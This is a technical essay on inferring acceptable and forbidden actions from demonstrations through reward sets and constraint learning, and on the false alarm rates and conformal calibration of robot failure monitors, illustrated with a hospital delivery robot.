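If the aspiration level is too high, the agent may never settle. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a rule that scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by its surplus or shortfall against the aspiration level. When no action reaches that level, the agent keeps exploring. If a hospital closed route D but left the level at 1.2, its robot could keep switching between A, B and C. These departures would result from the high aspiration level and would not be evidence about the merits of the routes.

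A low threshold allows harm even when the list of costs is complete. Shah and colleagues give the example of a novice who is satisfied with a slow or jerky landing as long as the spacecraft doesn't crash. A tired porter might likewise accept ten jolts per trip, so a robot that caused eight would pass, even though eight could ruin a fragile sample. The theorem guarantees that the demonstrator would find the robot's behavior acceptable, but someone else may bear the harm. Requiring the robot to also do better than the most careful worker would raise the standard.

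### Every reward that fits the demonstrations

An engineer can keep every reward that is consistent with the demonstrations, instead of choosing one to explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Together these rewards form the feasible reward set, an idea that *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) credits to 2021 work by Metelli and colleagues. For an optimal demonstrator, the set contains every reward under which nobody could do better than the demonstrator. This suggests a cautious test for departures, in which an action is shown to be unacceptable only if every reward in the set rules it out.

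Demonstrations alone cannot meet this test, because a reward that is the same for every action always fits them and rules out nothing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) identify this constant reward as a central difficulty and also construct the opposite case, a reward shared equally among the demonstrated actions with zero for all others. Ten trips by A fit both the constant reward (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and its opposite (1, 0, 0, 0) perfectly.

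Kim and colleagues do not require an optimal demonstrator. For each demonstrator, someone declares a limit ε on how far that person falls short of the best, and the set keeps only rewards that satisfy

best attainable value − demonstrator's value ≤ ε

for every demonstrator. They scale the rewards to add up to 1. Suppose a second worker always takes B, with a declared ε of 0.1. Under (1, 0, 0, 0) this worker would fall short by 1, so that reward drops out. Every remaining reward puts B within 0.1 of the best, which makes B acceptable for anyone who tolerates a loss of that size.

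*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) shows that a second, imperfect demonstrator can limit how bad an action could be when the best demonstrator never takes it. The more often the second demonstrator takes the action, the tighter the limit. Suppose a worker loses at most 0.1 per trip on average compared with always taking A. If they take B on every trip, B is at most 0.1 worse than A. If they take B on one trip in ten and A on the others, B could be worse by as much as 1.

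Ruling an action out takes more information, such as a comparison between demonstrators. If the hospital knows that a worker who always takes A outperforms one who always takes C by at least 0.05, every remaining reward puts C at least that far below A. This also rules out the constant reward. But C is no longer an untaken action, because someone had to take it to make the comparison possible. The comparison also doesn't settle whether D is unacceptable.

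Kim and colleagues also offer a penalty for actions that nobody demonstrated. It requires each of them to fall short by at least δ, which leads to a simple bound:

agent's shortfall ≥ δ × (share of time on untaken actions) − (smallest declared ε).

With δ = 0.2 and a smallest ε of 0.05, a robot that makes half its trips by routes the demonstrator did not take falls short by at least 0.05. The penalty expresses residual prohibition mathematically. It helps an engineer choose a reward that discourages unfamiliar behaviour, but it is not evidence against B or D, because the engineer assumed the shortfall.

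The approach combines what several people know better than a standard method based on noisy rationality does. Kim and colleagues simulated a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew one portal and walked past the others. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly best policy under the inferred reward dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With the standard method, it barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. With 20 demonstrators, 19 walk past any given portal, and a method that fits frequencies can easily wrongly treat this as evidence against using it. An agent that used all the portals would improve on its demonstrators by behaving differently from every one of them.

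They found a similar pattern with a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned score was higher for a correct response than for a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The noisy-rational method averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing. In both experiments, the program still had to pick one reward from the set. The researchers recommend the one that scores the demonstrators furthest above a baseline known or assumed to be much worse, so part of the success depends on that additional assumption.

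The results also depend on ε, which can exclude the true reward if it is too small and excludes very little if it is too large. When nobody knows the right value, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose limit and tightening it while checking performance on separate data. This is reasonable for training an agent, but using it to judge departures requires an independent measure of performance, which the engineer often lacks.

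Lazzati and colleagues also prove that no program can learn the full set efficiently when the number of situations is very large, even if the rewards and the environment have a simple linear structure. They propose scoring each reward by how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible behavior under it, where a smaller shortfall means better compatibility. A program can estimate this score efficiently in such linear environments because the amount of data it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of situations.

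We can also use compatibility to check a known reward. Under the hospital's recorded task reward, a worker who always takes A falls 0.5 short of the best route, D, which is worth 1.5. If the hospital is confident that its staff come within 0.1 of the best available route, then either the recorded reward leaves something out or the staff could not really choose D.

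## How can forbidden actions be told from untaken ones?

A worker who always takes route A loses no task reward by skipping route B, but loses 0.5 on every trip by skipping route D. Constraint inference treats an untaken action as possibly forbidden if, like D, it would have earned more than the demonstrator's choice. A competent person who passes up a better result probably has a reason that the task reward leaves out.

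### Shortcuts that nobody took

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, built an algorithm on this idea. They assume that each demonstration is the cheapest permitted way to do its task, where the cost might be the length of a path. Any cheaper way must then break a rule that the program doesn't know. The program works in three steps:

1. Search for cheaper trajectories that the machine could physically follow and that start and end where the demonstration did.
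2. Divide the space into cells. Mark every cell on a demonstration as safe, and require at least one forbidden cell on every cheaper trajectory.
3. Look for ways to label the remaining cells that meet these requirements. A cell is certainly forbidden if no valid labelling makes it safe.

If each hospital route is one cell, a single trip by A is enough for the program to mark D as forbidden. It does not classify B or C as forbidden or allowed, because neither scores higher than A. This answer is right, but it depends on exact scores and on the worker knowing every route. If B earned 1.01 instead of 1, the program would mark B as forbidden too. It would also mark D as forbidden if D were a new corridor the worker didn't know about.

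Chou and colleagues relax the rule for demonstrators who are only roughly efficient. When people steered a simulated car, the program treated a path as certainly forbidden only if its cost was less than 90 per cent of the demonstrated path's. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the probability that the path was forbidden fell steadily from 1 to 0. So if the demonstrated route takes 10 minutes, an untaken route of 9.8 minutes has a 20 per cent probability of being forbidden. The inferred map had a larger error in this experiment than in any of their others.

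Trajectories that score better than the demonstrations on the task's objective help greatly in identifying what is forbidden. In a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden area, there are about 33.5 million possible forbidden sets. Four demonstrations reduce these to 256, and adding the better-scoring trajectories leaves three. More demonstrations cannot separate those three, because no better-scoring trajectory passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

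More generally, the method can't confirm that the middle of a forbidden area is forbidden. Any path there has to cross the edge first, and a ban on the edge is enough to explain why nobody took the path. Chou and colleagues prove that a program can be certain only about forbidden states within one step of the edge. The method also can't detect rules that never block a shortcut. For example, efficient deliveries will not reveal that the hospital also bans robots from a slow corridor behind the kitchens.

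The 2018 method requires a model of how the machine moves. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn this model from the demonstrations. Their program makes random changes to short stretches of demonstrated behaviour, predicts the results, and keeps the versions that would have earned more reward. It then trains a neural network to score the states in those versions as forbidden, so nobody has to break a rule to provide the data.

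The comparison includes an estimate of later rewards, since a quick gain could lead to a bad position. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is optimal and the estimates are exact, a version that earns more reward must break a rule at some step. The proof doesn't identify which step, so the network learns from the average over all steps and can also mark states where no rule was broken.

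In four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the true and inferred forbidden areas was 0.707, where overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two earlier methods that also had access to runs that might break the rules averaged 0.425 and 0.379. But none of the methods had to determine how much to forbid, because the researchers marked the highest-scoring 15 per cent of positions as forbidden for every method.

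### Which bans are most likely?

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank possible bans by how well they explain the demonstrations. They assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who chooses only among permitted trajectories. If C is a set of bans that no demonstration breaks, the likelihood of N demonstrations is

P(demonstrations | C) = Π exp(β × R(ξ)) / Z(C)^N,

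where the product runs over the demonstrated trajectories ξ, R(ξ) is a trajectory's total reward, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β × R) over every trajectory that C permits. If any demonstration breaks a ban, the likelihood is zero.

Adding a ban changes only Z(C), and a smaller Z(C) makes the demonstrations more likely. The best ban is therefore the one that removes the most probable behaviour without removing a demonstration. Scobee and Sastry point out that a program free to choose any set of bans would forbid everything outside the demonstrations. Their algorithm adds bans one at a time to avoid this:

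1. Start with no bans.
2. For each state, action or feature that is missing from the demonstrations, calculate how often it would appear under the current bans.
3. Provisionally ban the one that would appear most often.
4. Check how much the ban reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded behaviour and the model's predictions. Stop without adding the ban if the reduction is no larger than a chosen threshold. Otherwise, keep the ban and return to step 2.

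The table applies this to ten trips by A with β = 2.

| Bans so far | Z for one trip | Probability of A | Latest ban multiplies the likelihood by | Reduction in divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.91 | 0.181 | | |
| D | 20.83 | 0.355 | 855 | 0.68 |
| D and B | 13.44 | 0.550 | 80 | 0.44 |
| D, B and C | 7.39 | 1 | 396 | 0.60 |

The first ban is right and the second is wrong. The third is also wrong if the hospital tolerates a slightly slower delivery. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their experiments, which would allow all three bans. A threshold of 0.5 would stop the program after it banned D, but it would fail if D were worth only 1.1. Banning D would then reduce the divergence by just 0.36, so any threshold low enough to allow a ban on D would also allow one on B.

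As with strong sampling, the formula assumes that each trip is a fresh choice. One trip by A multiplies the likelihood of a ban on B by 1.55, and the formula raises this to the tenth power to get 80. If the worker acts from habit, the assumption fails and only the first choice counts, so the factor for B stays at 1.55 and the factor for D drops from 855 to 1.96.

The two factors differ widely if the worker made that one choice carefully. With β = 10, a single choice of A multiplies the odds of a ban on D by 64, but the factor for B is only 1.73. Because A and B are equally good, the factor for B stays below 2 however careful the worker is. With a prior of 0.2 for each ban, the probability that D is forbidden rises to 0.94, while the probability that B is forbidden, given the ban on D, rises only to 0.30. An engineer should therefore count decisions rather than trips, and can trust the result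 for D only if the worker knew about D when choosing.

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on simulated journeys across a grid of 81 squares. With 100 demonstrations, it found forbidden squares, a forbidden move and a forbidden feature. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the goal would make that move anyway. The false positive rate, which is the share of inferred bans that were not real, rose when they lowered the threshold and fell when they added demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the record closely and still contain many false bans. In the route example, two of the three bans are false, so the false positive rate is 67 per cent.

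They also divided a floor into one-foot squares and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle but missed some of its squares, and it added three false bans elsewhere. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but would probably also have added more false bans.

In the walking experiment, the researchers first recorded people crossing the empty floor and learned an ordinary reward from those walks, so they could compare behaviour with and without the obstacle. A hospital could do the same if it had delivery records from before the ban. A worker who used D until the ban and then switched to A would provide much better evidence that D is forbidden than one who had always taken A.

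An inferred ban may also turn out to be only a physical limit of the demonstrator. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their algorithm would treat both as constraints, even though the acceleration limit need not apply to a car with a stronger engine.

### Learning one rule from many tasks

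*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) explains why methods that use a single task tend to forbid every action the demonstrator did not take. These methods compare the demonstrator with a learner that seeks the same reward. Engineers often train the learner to vary its behaviour, so it has some chance of visiting every reachable state. The constraint that best separates the learner from the demonstrator then forbids every state the demonstrator did not visit.

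Their remedy is to collect demonstrations of several tasks that share the same rules. A kitchen robot should not break plates, for example, whether it is making toast or washing up. The program treats learning as a game between a constraint and one policy per task:

1. For each task, find the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint.
2. Choose a new constraint c that makes the total of J(learner, c) − J(demonstrator, c) over all tasks as large as possible, where J is the expected cost that c assigns to a policy. To prevent large swings, include a penalty on extreme constraints.
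3. Repeat with the new constraint, taking the earlier policies into account as well.

Suppose the hospital also records laundry trips, for which the best permitted route is B, and waste collections, for which it is C. The records now show staff using A, B and C, so a ban on B would penalise the demonstrators as well as the learner. Staff still never take D, although it would be quickest for all three jobs. The extra tasks help because they give people a reason to change route, which another task best served by A would not.

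Kim and colleagues prove that, if the game on a single task runs long enough, the best policy under at least one of its constraints earns at least as much as the demonstrator and violates the true rule at most slightly more. The demonstrator need not be optimal, but the true rule must be among the candidate constraints. The guarantee covers the robot's own behaviour, not how accurately the constraint classifies other actions. A constraint that bans B, C and D meets the guarantee perfectly, because a robot that always takes A is as safe and efficient as the worker.

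With enough tasks, a similar guarantee covers new tasks of the same kind. Halving the allowed error requires about four times as many tasks. The guarantee holds only on average, so the robot could still break the rule on a particular task.

Identifying the rule itself takes much more. Kim and colleagues give a condition that requires as many demonstrators as there are combinations of situation and action, which is 648 for a grid of 81 squares with eight moves each. All of them must behave optimally, each must be able to earn more if the rule were lifted, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. Their policies must also lie in the interior of the set of possible policies, which in the hospital means taking every route at least occasionally. A worker who never takes D does not qualify, so the condition can identify a limit on how often staff use D, but not an absolute ban. Kim and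 colleagues consider full identification too strong a goal, since a robot needs the rule to be right only in places it has a reason to go.

In their main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned the walls of a maze from ten tasks. It could physically pass through the walls, but the demonstrators never did. A network trained on one task added false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their answers also failed. One network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls. In simpler tests with a speed limit and a boundary line, a single task was enough, because the researchers allowed only constraints that were linear functions of speed or position.

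### Is anything outside the demonstrations safe?

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, take a more cautious approach. Their method requires no information about what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. It describes each policy by the expected totals of some features and accepts a new policy only if its totals match a weighted average of the demonstrated policies' totals.

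For example, one worker's trips take 10 minutes and cause four jolts on average, while another's take six minutes and cause eight jolts. A new route that averages eight minutes and six jolts lies halfway between them, so the program accepts it even though nobody took it. This is safe if every rule limits a weighted sum of the features, because if two policies stay within such a limit, so does any average of them.

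The program rejects a route that takes five minutes and causes three jolts, even though it is better on both counts, because there might be a rule against going so fast. Lindner and colleagues prove that this caution is necessary unless we make further assumptions. For any policy outside the accepted set, some combination of rewards and rules would make all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe.

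Kim and colleagues object that this forces the learner to replay old behaviour, so it might perform very badly on a new task. Their method can accept behaviour outside the mixtures because it uses known rewards and a list of plausible rules. Lindner and colleagues reply that the rewards are often unknown. For example, drivers on the same road have different destinations and preferences, and an observer may know neither.

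A driving simulation suggests that mixtures are less restrictive than the objection implies. Lindner and colleagues trained their program on cars turning left or right at a junction, then tested it on driving straight on. It stayed safe and, with about 200 demonstrations, also performed well. With fewer, it sometimes found no acceptable policy and waited at the junction. This transfer was possible because the features described speed, position and heading as well as the direction of the turn.

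The mixture method will reject many good departures, while the method of Kim and colleagues may accept a bad one if the true rule is not among its candidates. The mixture test can show that a policy is acceptable, but a policy that fails it may be acceptable too.

### Learning from unlabelled behaviour

Demonstrations provide examples of permitted states but none of forbidden ones. Machine learning researchers call this problem positive-unlabelled learning, in which a program learns to separate two classes from confirmed members of one and an unlabelled mixture of both. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) applies it to robots.

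Their program first trains a policy to maximise reward and keeps only runs that beat the demonstration. With a 3 per cent allowance for imperfect demonstrators, D passes this filter but B and C do not. Even a robot that takes D starts at the pharmacy door, which is not forbidden, so the program labels a state on these runs as forbidden only if it is far enough from every demonstrated state. It then trains a classifier on the labels. The engineer has to choose the distance. If it were zero, the program would forbid almost everything the demonstrators did not visit.

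Peng and Billard tested two versions on a simulated robot arm that had to reach around tall cylinders.

| Measure | Version using reinforcement learning | Version that redirects the arm's velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden points that the program found | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| Points marked as forbidden that really were | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| Steps on which the arm broke the rule | 0.47% | 0.15% |

Both versions kept the arm safe, but more than half of the points they marked as forbidden were acceptable. A robot can often avoid some harmless space without much loss. A monitor that used the same map to check another robot would flag acceptable positions, though how often would depend on where that robot went.

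### Forbidden states and states beyond recovery

Even with ideal data, a program may learn a larger forbidden area than the demonstrator had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, use the example of a car in a forest. The rule is not to hit a tree, but a careful driver also avoids any combination of distance and speed that makes a crash unavoidable. Engineers call the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable a backward reachable tube.

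Qadri and colleagues prove that a driver who avoids the trees and one who avoids the whole tube have the same best policies, so safe demonstrations cannot show which rule a driver follows. Under ideal conditions, the learned constraint is the tube. These conditions include that at least one demonstrator sometimes visits each safe state.

In a test of this, two simulated cars, one agile and one sluggish, had to avoid the same round obstacle on about 200 tasks each. The learned areas resembled the true tubes, and the sluggish car's was larger because it needed more room to turn. A monitor for the same car can use such an area to raise the alarm as the car is about to enter the tube, while there's still time to act. But the area can be wrong for a different car. A constraint learned from the sluggish car would forbid turns that the agile one could complete safely.

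The same could happen in the hospital if porters with heavy trolleys slow down well before the doors of intensive care. A robot with better brakes could safely slow down later, but the learned rule would forbid it. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from machines that handle differently and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint rules out.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses the tube to build safety filters. A filter lets an ordinary controller steer towards the goal and changes its commands only when they would lead to danger. The table compares filters trained on labels from a learned constraint with those trained on the true labels.

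| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, learned labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot and obstacle | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor drone | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels worked almost as well as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the drone. In the first task, the constraint also marked safe areas far from the obstacle as forbidden, because the demonstrators had stayed near it. Yang and Sibai warn that the forbidden area will be too large if a demonstrator departs from the ordinary controller for reasons other than safety. A worker's habit of taking A would cause this error if the controller sometimes chose B.

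### Rules that allow exceptions

The methods above mostly look for hard constraints, which a demonstrator never breaks, so a single exception can make them miss a rule. If the worker went through intensive care once in 100 trips because of an emergency, Scobee and Sastry's likelihood for a ban on D would be zero. But an unrestricted worker with β = 2 would take D on about 49 of those trips, so something clearly discouraged the observed worker from taking it.

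A soft constraint limits how often or how much something may happen. Peng and Billard credit Glazier and colleagues, and McPherson and colleagues, with extending the likelihood method to soft or probabilistic constraints. Lindner and colleagues' limits on expected cost also allow occasional exceptions. One departure may therefore prove very little. Suppose robots may use D on 10 per cent of trips on average. A robot that takes D with a probability of 10 per cent on each trip obeys this rule, but it has about a 7 per cent chance of taking D three or more times in ten trips.

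### Does a separate constraint improve on a reward?

An engineer could skip constraints and use inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward that makes D unattractive. According to Qadri and colleagues, Hugessen and colleagues showed in 2024 that learning some kinds of constraint from a single task reduces to ordinary reward learning, which is simpler to program. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an engineer could also learn a reward and convert it into a constraint, though this may be no simpler than learning the constraint directly.

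A reward is not always enough to capture a soft constraint. If the hospital allows D on 10 per cent of trips, the best policy takes D that often and A or B otherwise. A reward can make this mixture optimal only if it scores D the same as the other routes in the mixture, but then always taking D, which breaks the rule, is optimal too. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some problems, every reward the program could infer makes at least one rule-breaking policy optimal.

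The mixture is even harder to explain across several tasks. Suppose D is worth 0.5 more than A for ordinary deliveries and 2 more for urgent ones. To explain the mixture in both tasks, a penalty on D would have to be exactly 0.5 for ordinary deliveries and exactly 2 for urgent ones. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the shared constraint a different weight in each task.

In Lindner and colleagues' grid experiments, the mixture method always produced safe policies, but none of the reward-learning methods did, even one that knew the demonstrators' true rewards. The grids limited how often the agent could visit certain squares, a kind of rule that rewards represent badly, so the result may not carry over to absolute bans.

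Zhang and colleagues tested their method on absolute bans, comparing it with IQ-Learn, which learns to imitate without producing a separate constraint. In three of the four mazes, IQ-Learn spent less time in forbidden areas than the new method, but it reached the goal from only about 5, 7 and 14 of 20 starting points. With a simulated four-legged robot, IQ-Learn broke the rule on 145 of 1,000 steps, compared with 15 for the new method, and earned about a tenth of the reward. However, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of a separate constraint, because the new method started with the true task reward and learned the constraint from expert runs alone, while IQ-Learn's data also included poorer runs that could break the rule.

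## How often do departure alarms go off without cause?

Most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even if it flags only a small share of acceptable actions, because unacceptable actions are usually rare. Suppose 10 of a robot's 1,000 actions are unacceptable, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the acceptable ones. On average it will flag 9 unacceptable actions and 49.5 acceptable ones, so only about 15 per cent of its flags will be correct.

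The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the monitor flags, here 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 15 per cent. If b is the share of actions that are unacceptable, t the share of these that the monitor catches, and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = b × t / ( b × t + (1 − b) × f ).

| Unacceptable actions per 1,000 | Caught | False alarm rate | Precision |
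|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 2% |

Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 per cent triples precision, while catching every unacceptable action barely improves it. Precision falls as the robot gets better. If retraining cuts the robot's mistakes to a tenth, the share of the same monitor's flags that are correct falls from about one in seven to about one in 57.

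### Monitors that learn only from success

Robots can fail in too many ways for engineers to collect examples of them all, and causing failures on purpose can be dangerous. Several research groups have therefore built monitors that learn only from successful runs and treat a departure from them as a warning. The groups count a false alarm if the monitor gives a warning at any point in a run that ends in success.

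If a monitor has a 5 per cent chance of flagging each acceptable action, and a run contains 20 independent actions, it will flag 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent, of flawless runs. To flag only 5 per cent of flawless runs, it must flag no more than about one in 390 acceptable actions.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, monitored robots that plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. The monitor draws many samples of each plan, measures how much they differ from samples of the previous plan where the two overlap, and adds up the differences over the run. It raises an alarm if the total passes the 95th percentile of the totals from 50 successful runs. A second monitor uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the robot is making progress.

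The table shows results from a simulation in which two robots close a box. They succeeded in 91 per cent of runs with familiar boxes and in 41 per cent with boxes of new sizes.

| What the monitor scores | Failures caught, familiar boxes | Good runs flagged, familiar boxes | Failures caught, new boxes | Good runs flagged, new boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the sampled actions | 33% | 6% | 28% | 0% |
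| How unlike past successes the situation looks | 25% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Consistency of plans over time | 100% | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Consistency, plus the video check | 100% | 14% | 100% | 10% |

The monitor that scored how the situation looked flagged every run with a new box, even those in which the robots closed it. It correctly detected that the boxes were new, but a new box did not mean that the robots were failing. The same kind of score did well in another simulation, where unfamiliar situations coincided with failure.

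The consistency monitor missed many failures in which the robot acted consistently, for example by moving steadily to put an object in the wrong place. It caught only 44 per cent of these failures alone, but 93 per cent when combined with the video monitor. On a real robot that pushed a chair, the two monitors together caught all ten failures and flagged one of ten good runs. One flag in ten good runs is compatible with a true false alarm rate anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent.

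A third of the runs across familiar and new boxes failed, and about 89 per cent of the consistency monitor's flags were correct. If only one run in 100 failed and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, that share would drop to 14 per cent.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a network to learn how a camera's view normally changes after a surgical robot receives a given series of commands. Their monitor scores how far the actual view departs from this learned pattern. They set its threshold using the highest score from each of a set of successful runs. They tested the monitor on two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and on two tasks with a real robot, pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt.

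With the camera on the robot's wrist, the main version caught 95.6 per cent of failures and flagged 2.5 per cent of good runs. The averages over four versions that differed only in the random numbers used in training were 93.4 and 4.7 per cent. If failures were as rare as one in 100 runs, 28 per cent of the main version's alarms would be for real failures, compared with 17 per cent at the average rates. The researchers induced 230 of the 320 failures, for instance by forcing the gripper open or freezing the camera image, so the detection rate could differ for failures that arise in ordinary use.

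### Why variance misleads

Variance detected few failures in the box simulation, and Agia and colleagues found that it also did poorly on a task with several good ways to proceed. Suppose a bed blocks the middle of a corridor and a robot can pass on either side. The table compares the steering angles that three policies might choose.

| Steering angles, each equally likely | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
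| 30° left or 30° right | 900 | 0.69 |
| 20° left, 10° left, straight ahead, 10° right or 20° right | 200 | 1.61 |
| Always straight ahead | 0 | 0 |

The policy that always passes clearly on one side has the largest variance, because its two good options are far apart. Entropy doesn't depend on the distance between actions, so it is higher for the policy with no clear plan.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy for this reason. Its monitor samples a batch of plans, sorts the actions for each future moment into bins, calculates the entropy for each moment and adds up the results. Entropy is still an imperfect guide, because it is zero for the robot that always drives straight into the bed and rises with the number of good options. Eight equally likely good options have an entropy of 2.08, higher than that of the policy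 with no clear plan.

The monitor also scores how unfamiliar the situation is. One neural network has fixed random weights, and the engineer trains another to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The two networks' outputs tend to differ when an observation is unlike those from the successful runs. An alarm requires high scores for both entropy and unfamiliarity over a short period, because robots can handle some new situations and successful robots are sometimes uncertain. In five simulated and real environments, this combination was more accurate and gave earlier warnings than the methods the researchers compared it with. However, a hospital robot that was certain about taking route D would not set off the alarm, no matter how unfamiliar intensive care looked.

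Checking whether a robot's plans stay consistent over time is another way to allow for several good options. Suppose a robot's plan is equally likely to go left or right around the bed, and its next plan goes left with probability 0.9. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new plan from the old one is 0.368, and later divergences are zero if the plans don't change. If the plans instead alternate between a 0.9 probability of left and a 0.9 probability of right, each switch adds 1.76, or 17.6 over ten switches. The running total therefore separates a robot that chooses a side from one that wavers. Römer and colleagues object that this score still tends to treat the moment of choice as uncertainty, so a long task with many such choices could build up a high total without anything going wrong.

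### What calibration guarantees

These monitors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a method that uses scores from past runs to limit the false alarm rate. Suppose an engineer has scores from 19 successful runs and uses the highest as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same process, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it has the highest score of all, and so causes a false alarm, is 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. In general, for N successful runs and a target rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

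⌈(N + 1) × (1 − α)⌉,

counting from the lowest and rounding up. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution of scores.

The guarantee has to cover a whole run, not each moment separately. Huang and colleagues therefore rank runs by their highest score. Agia and colleagues use a running total that never decreases, so its final value is also its highest. Römer and colleagues let the threshold change during the run, because normal scores are often lowest at the start. At each moment, they set it to the average score of successful runs at that point, plus a margin.

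The number of calibration runs limits how low a false alarm rate an engineer can guarantee. Ten runs cannot guarantee a rate below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, so the 95th percentile of the ten runs with the real chair does not guarantee a rate of 5 per cent.

Even with enough runs, the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. With 19 runs, there is a 13.5 per cent chance (0.9^19) that none scores in the top 10 per cent of good runs, so about one engineer in seven would have a false alarm rate above 10 per cent.

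If two monitors each have a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent and either can raise the alarm, the combined rate could reach 10 per cent. If both must agree, the combined rate stays at or below 5 per cent, but the pair will miss any failure that either one misses.

Conformal prediction limits the monitor's false alarm rate but doesn't guarantee that it will detect failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm has a false alarm rate of zero. Agia and colleagues point out that guaranteeing detection would require failed runs as well as successful ones. Conformal prediction also doesn't guarantee precision, which depends on how often the robot fails.

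### When the guarantee lapses

The ranking argument works only if new successful runs come from the same process as the calibration runs, which seriously limits its use for judging departures. The calibration runs are the trained robot's own, so if it already takes route B on a fifth of its successful trips, the threshold will probably allow B even if the demonstrator never took it. But the guarantee covers only familiar kinds of acceptable behaviour, so it does not apply to a new departure, such as the robot taking B for the first time because a bed blocks A.

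In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when conditions change. They compared nine scores, and the most consistent used only what the robot observed. For this score, a network learns to transform observations from successful runs into numbers that follow a bell curve. Unfamiliar observations tend to give numbers far from the centre, and the score is the square of that distance. The threshold again varies during a run.

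The researchers used four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and had a real two-armed robot fold a towel and clean up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of good runs left alone. When the best-performing score was picked for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. These averages are somewhat inflated, because an engineer would have to choose a score before seeing the results.

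Balanced accuracy can also hide large differences in false alarm rates. A monitor that catches 57 per cent of failures and flags 5 per cent of good runs has a balanced accuracy of 76 per cent, and so does one that catches 92 per cent and flags 40 per cent. If one run in 100 failed, 10 per cent of the first monitor's alarms would be correct, compared with 2 per cent of the second's.

In simulation, alarm thresholds set under the original conditions still worked well after the researchers moved a camera by 10 centimetres during the run. They worked less well on the real robot when it had to fold a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, or clean with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. In those tests, some monitors flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds based on successful runs under the changed conditions worked better, but someone has to collect those runs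 first.

Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these flags may have been correct, because the successful runs were often slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. This is reasonable if smooth movement is part of the task. But success should be defined before the test, because almost any monitor looks better if the successful runs it flagged can be relabelled as failures afterwards.

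### Alerts on unusual treatment

The University of Pittsburgh's *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting* describes a project to test whether hospital clinicians' unusual treatment decisions are errors often enough to justify an alert. The project's programs compare each decision with the care that similar past patients received, so a rare disease does not by itself cause an alert.

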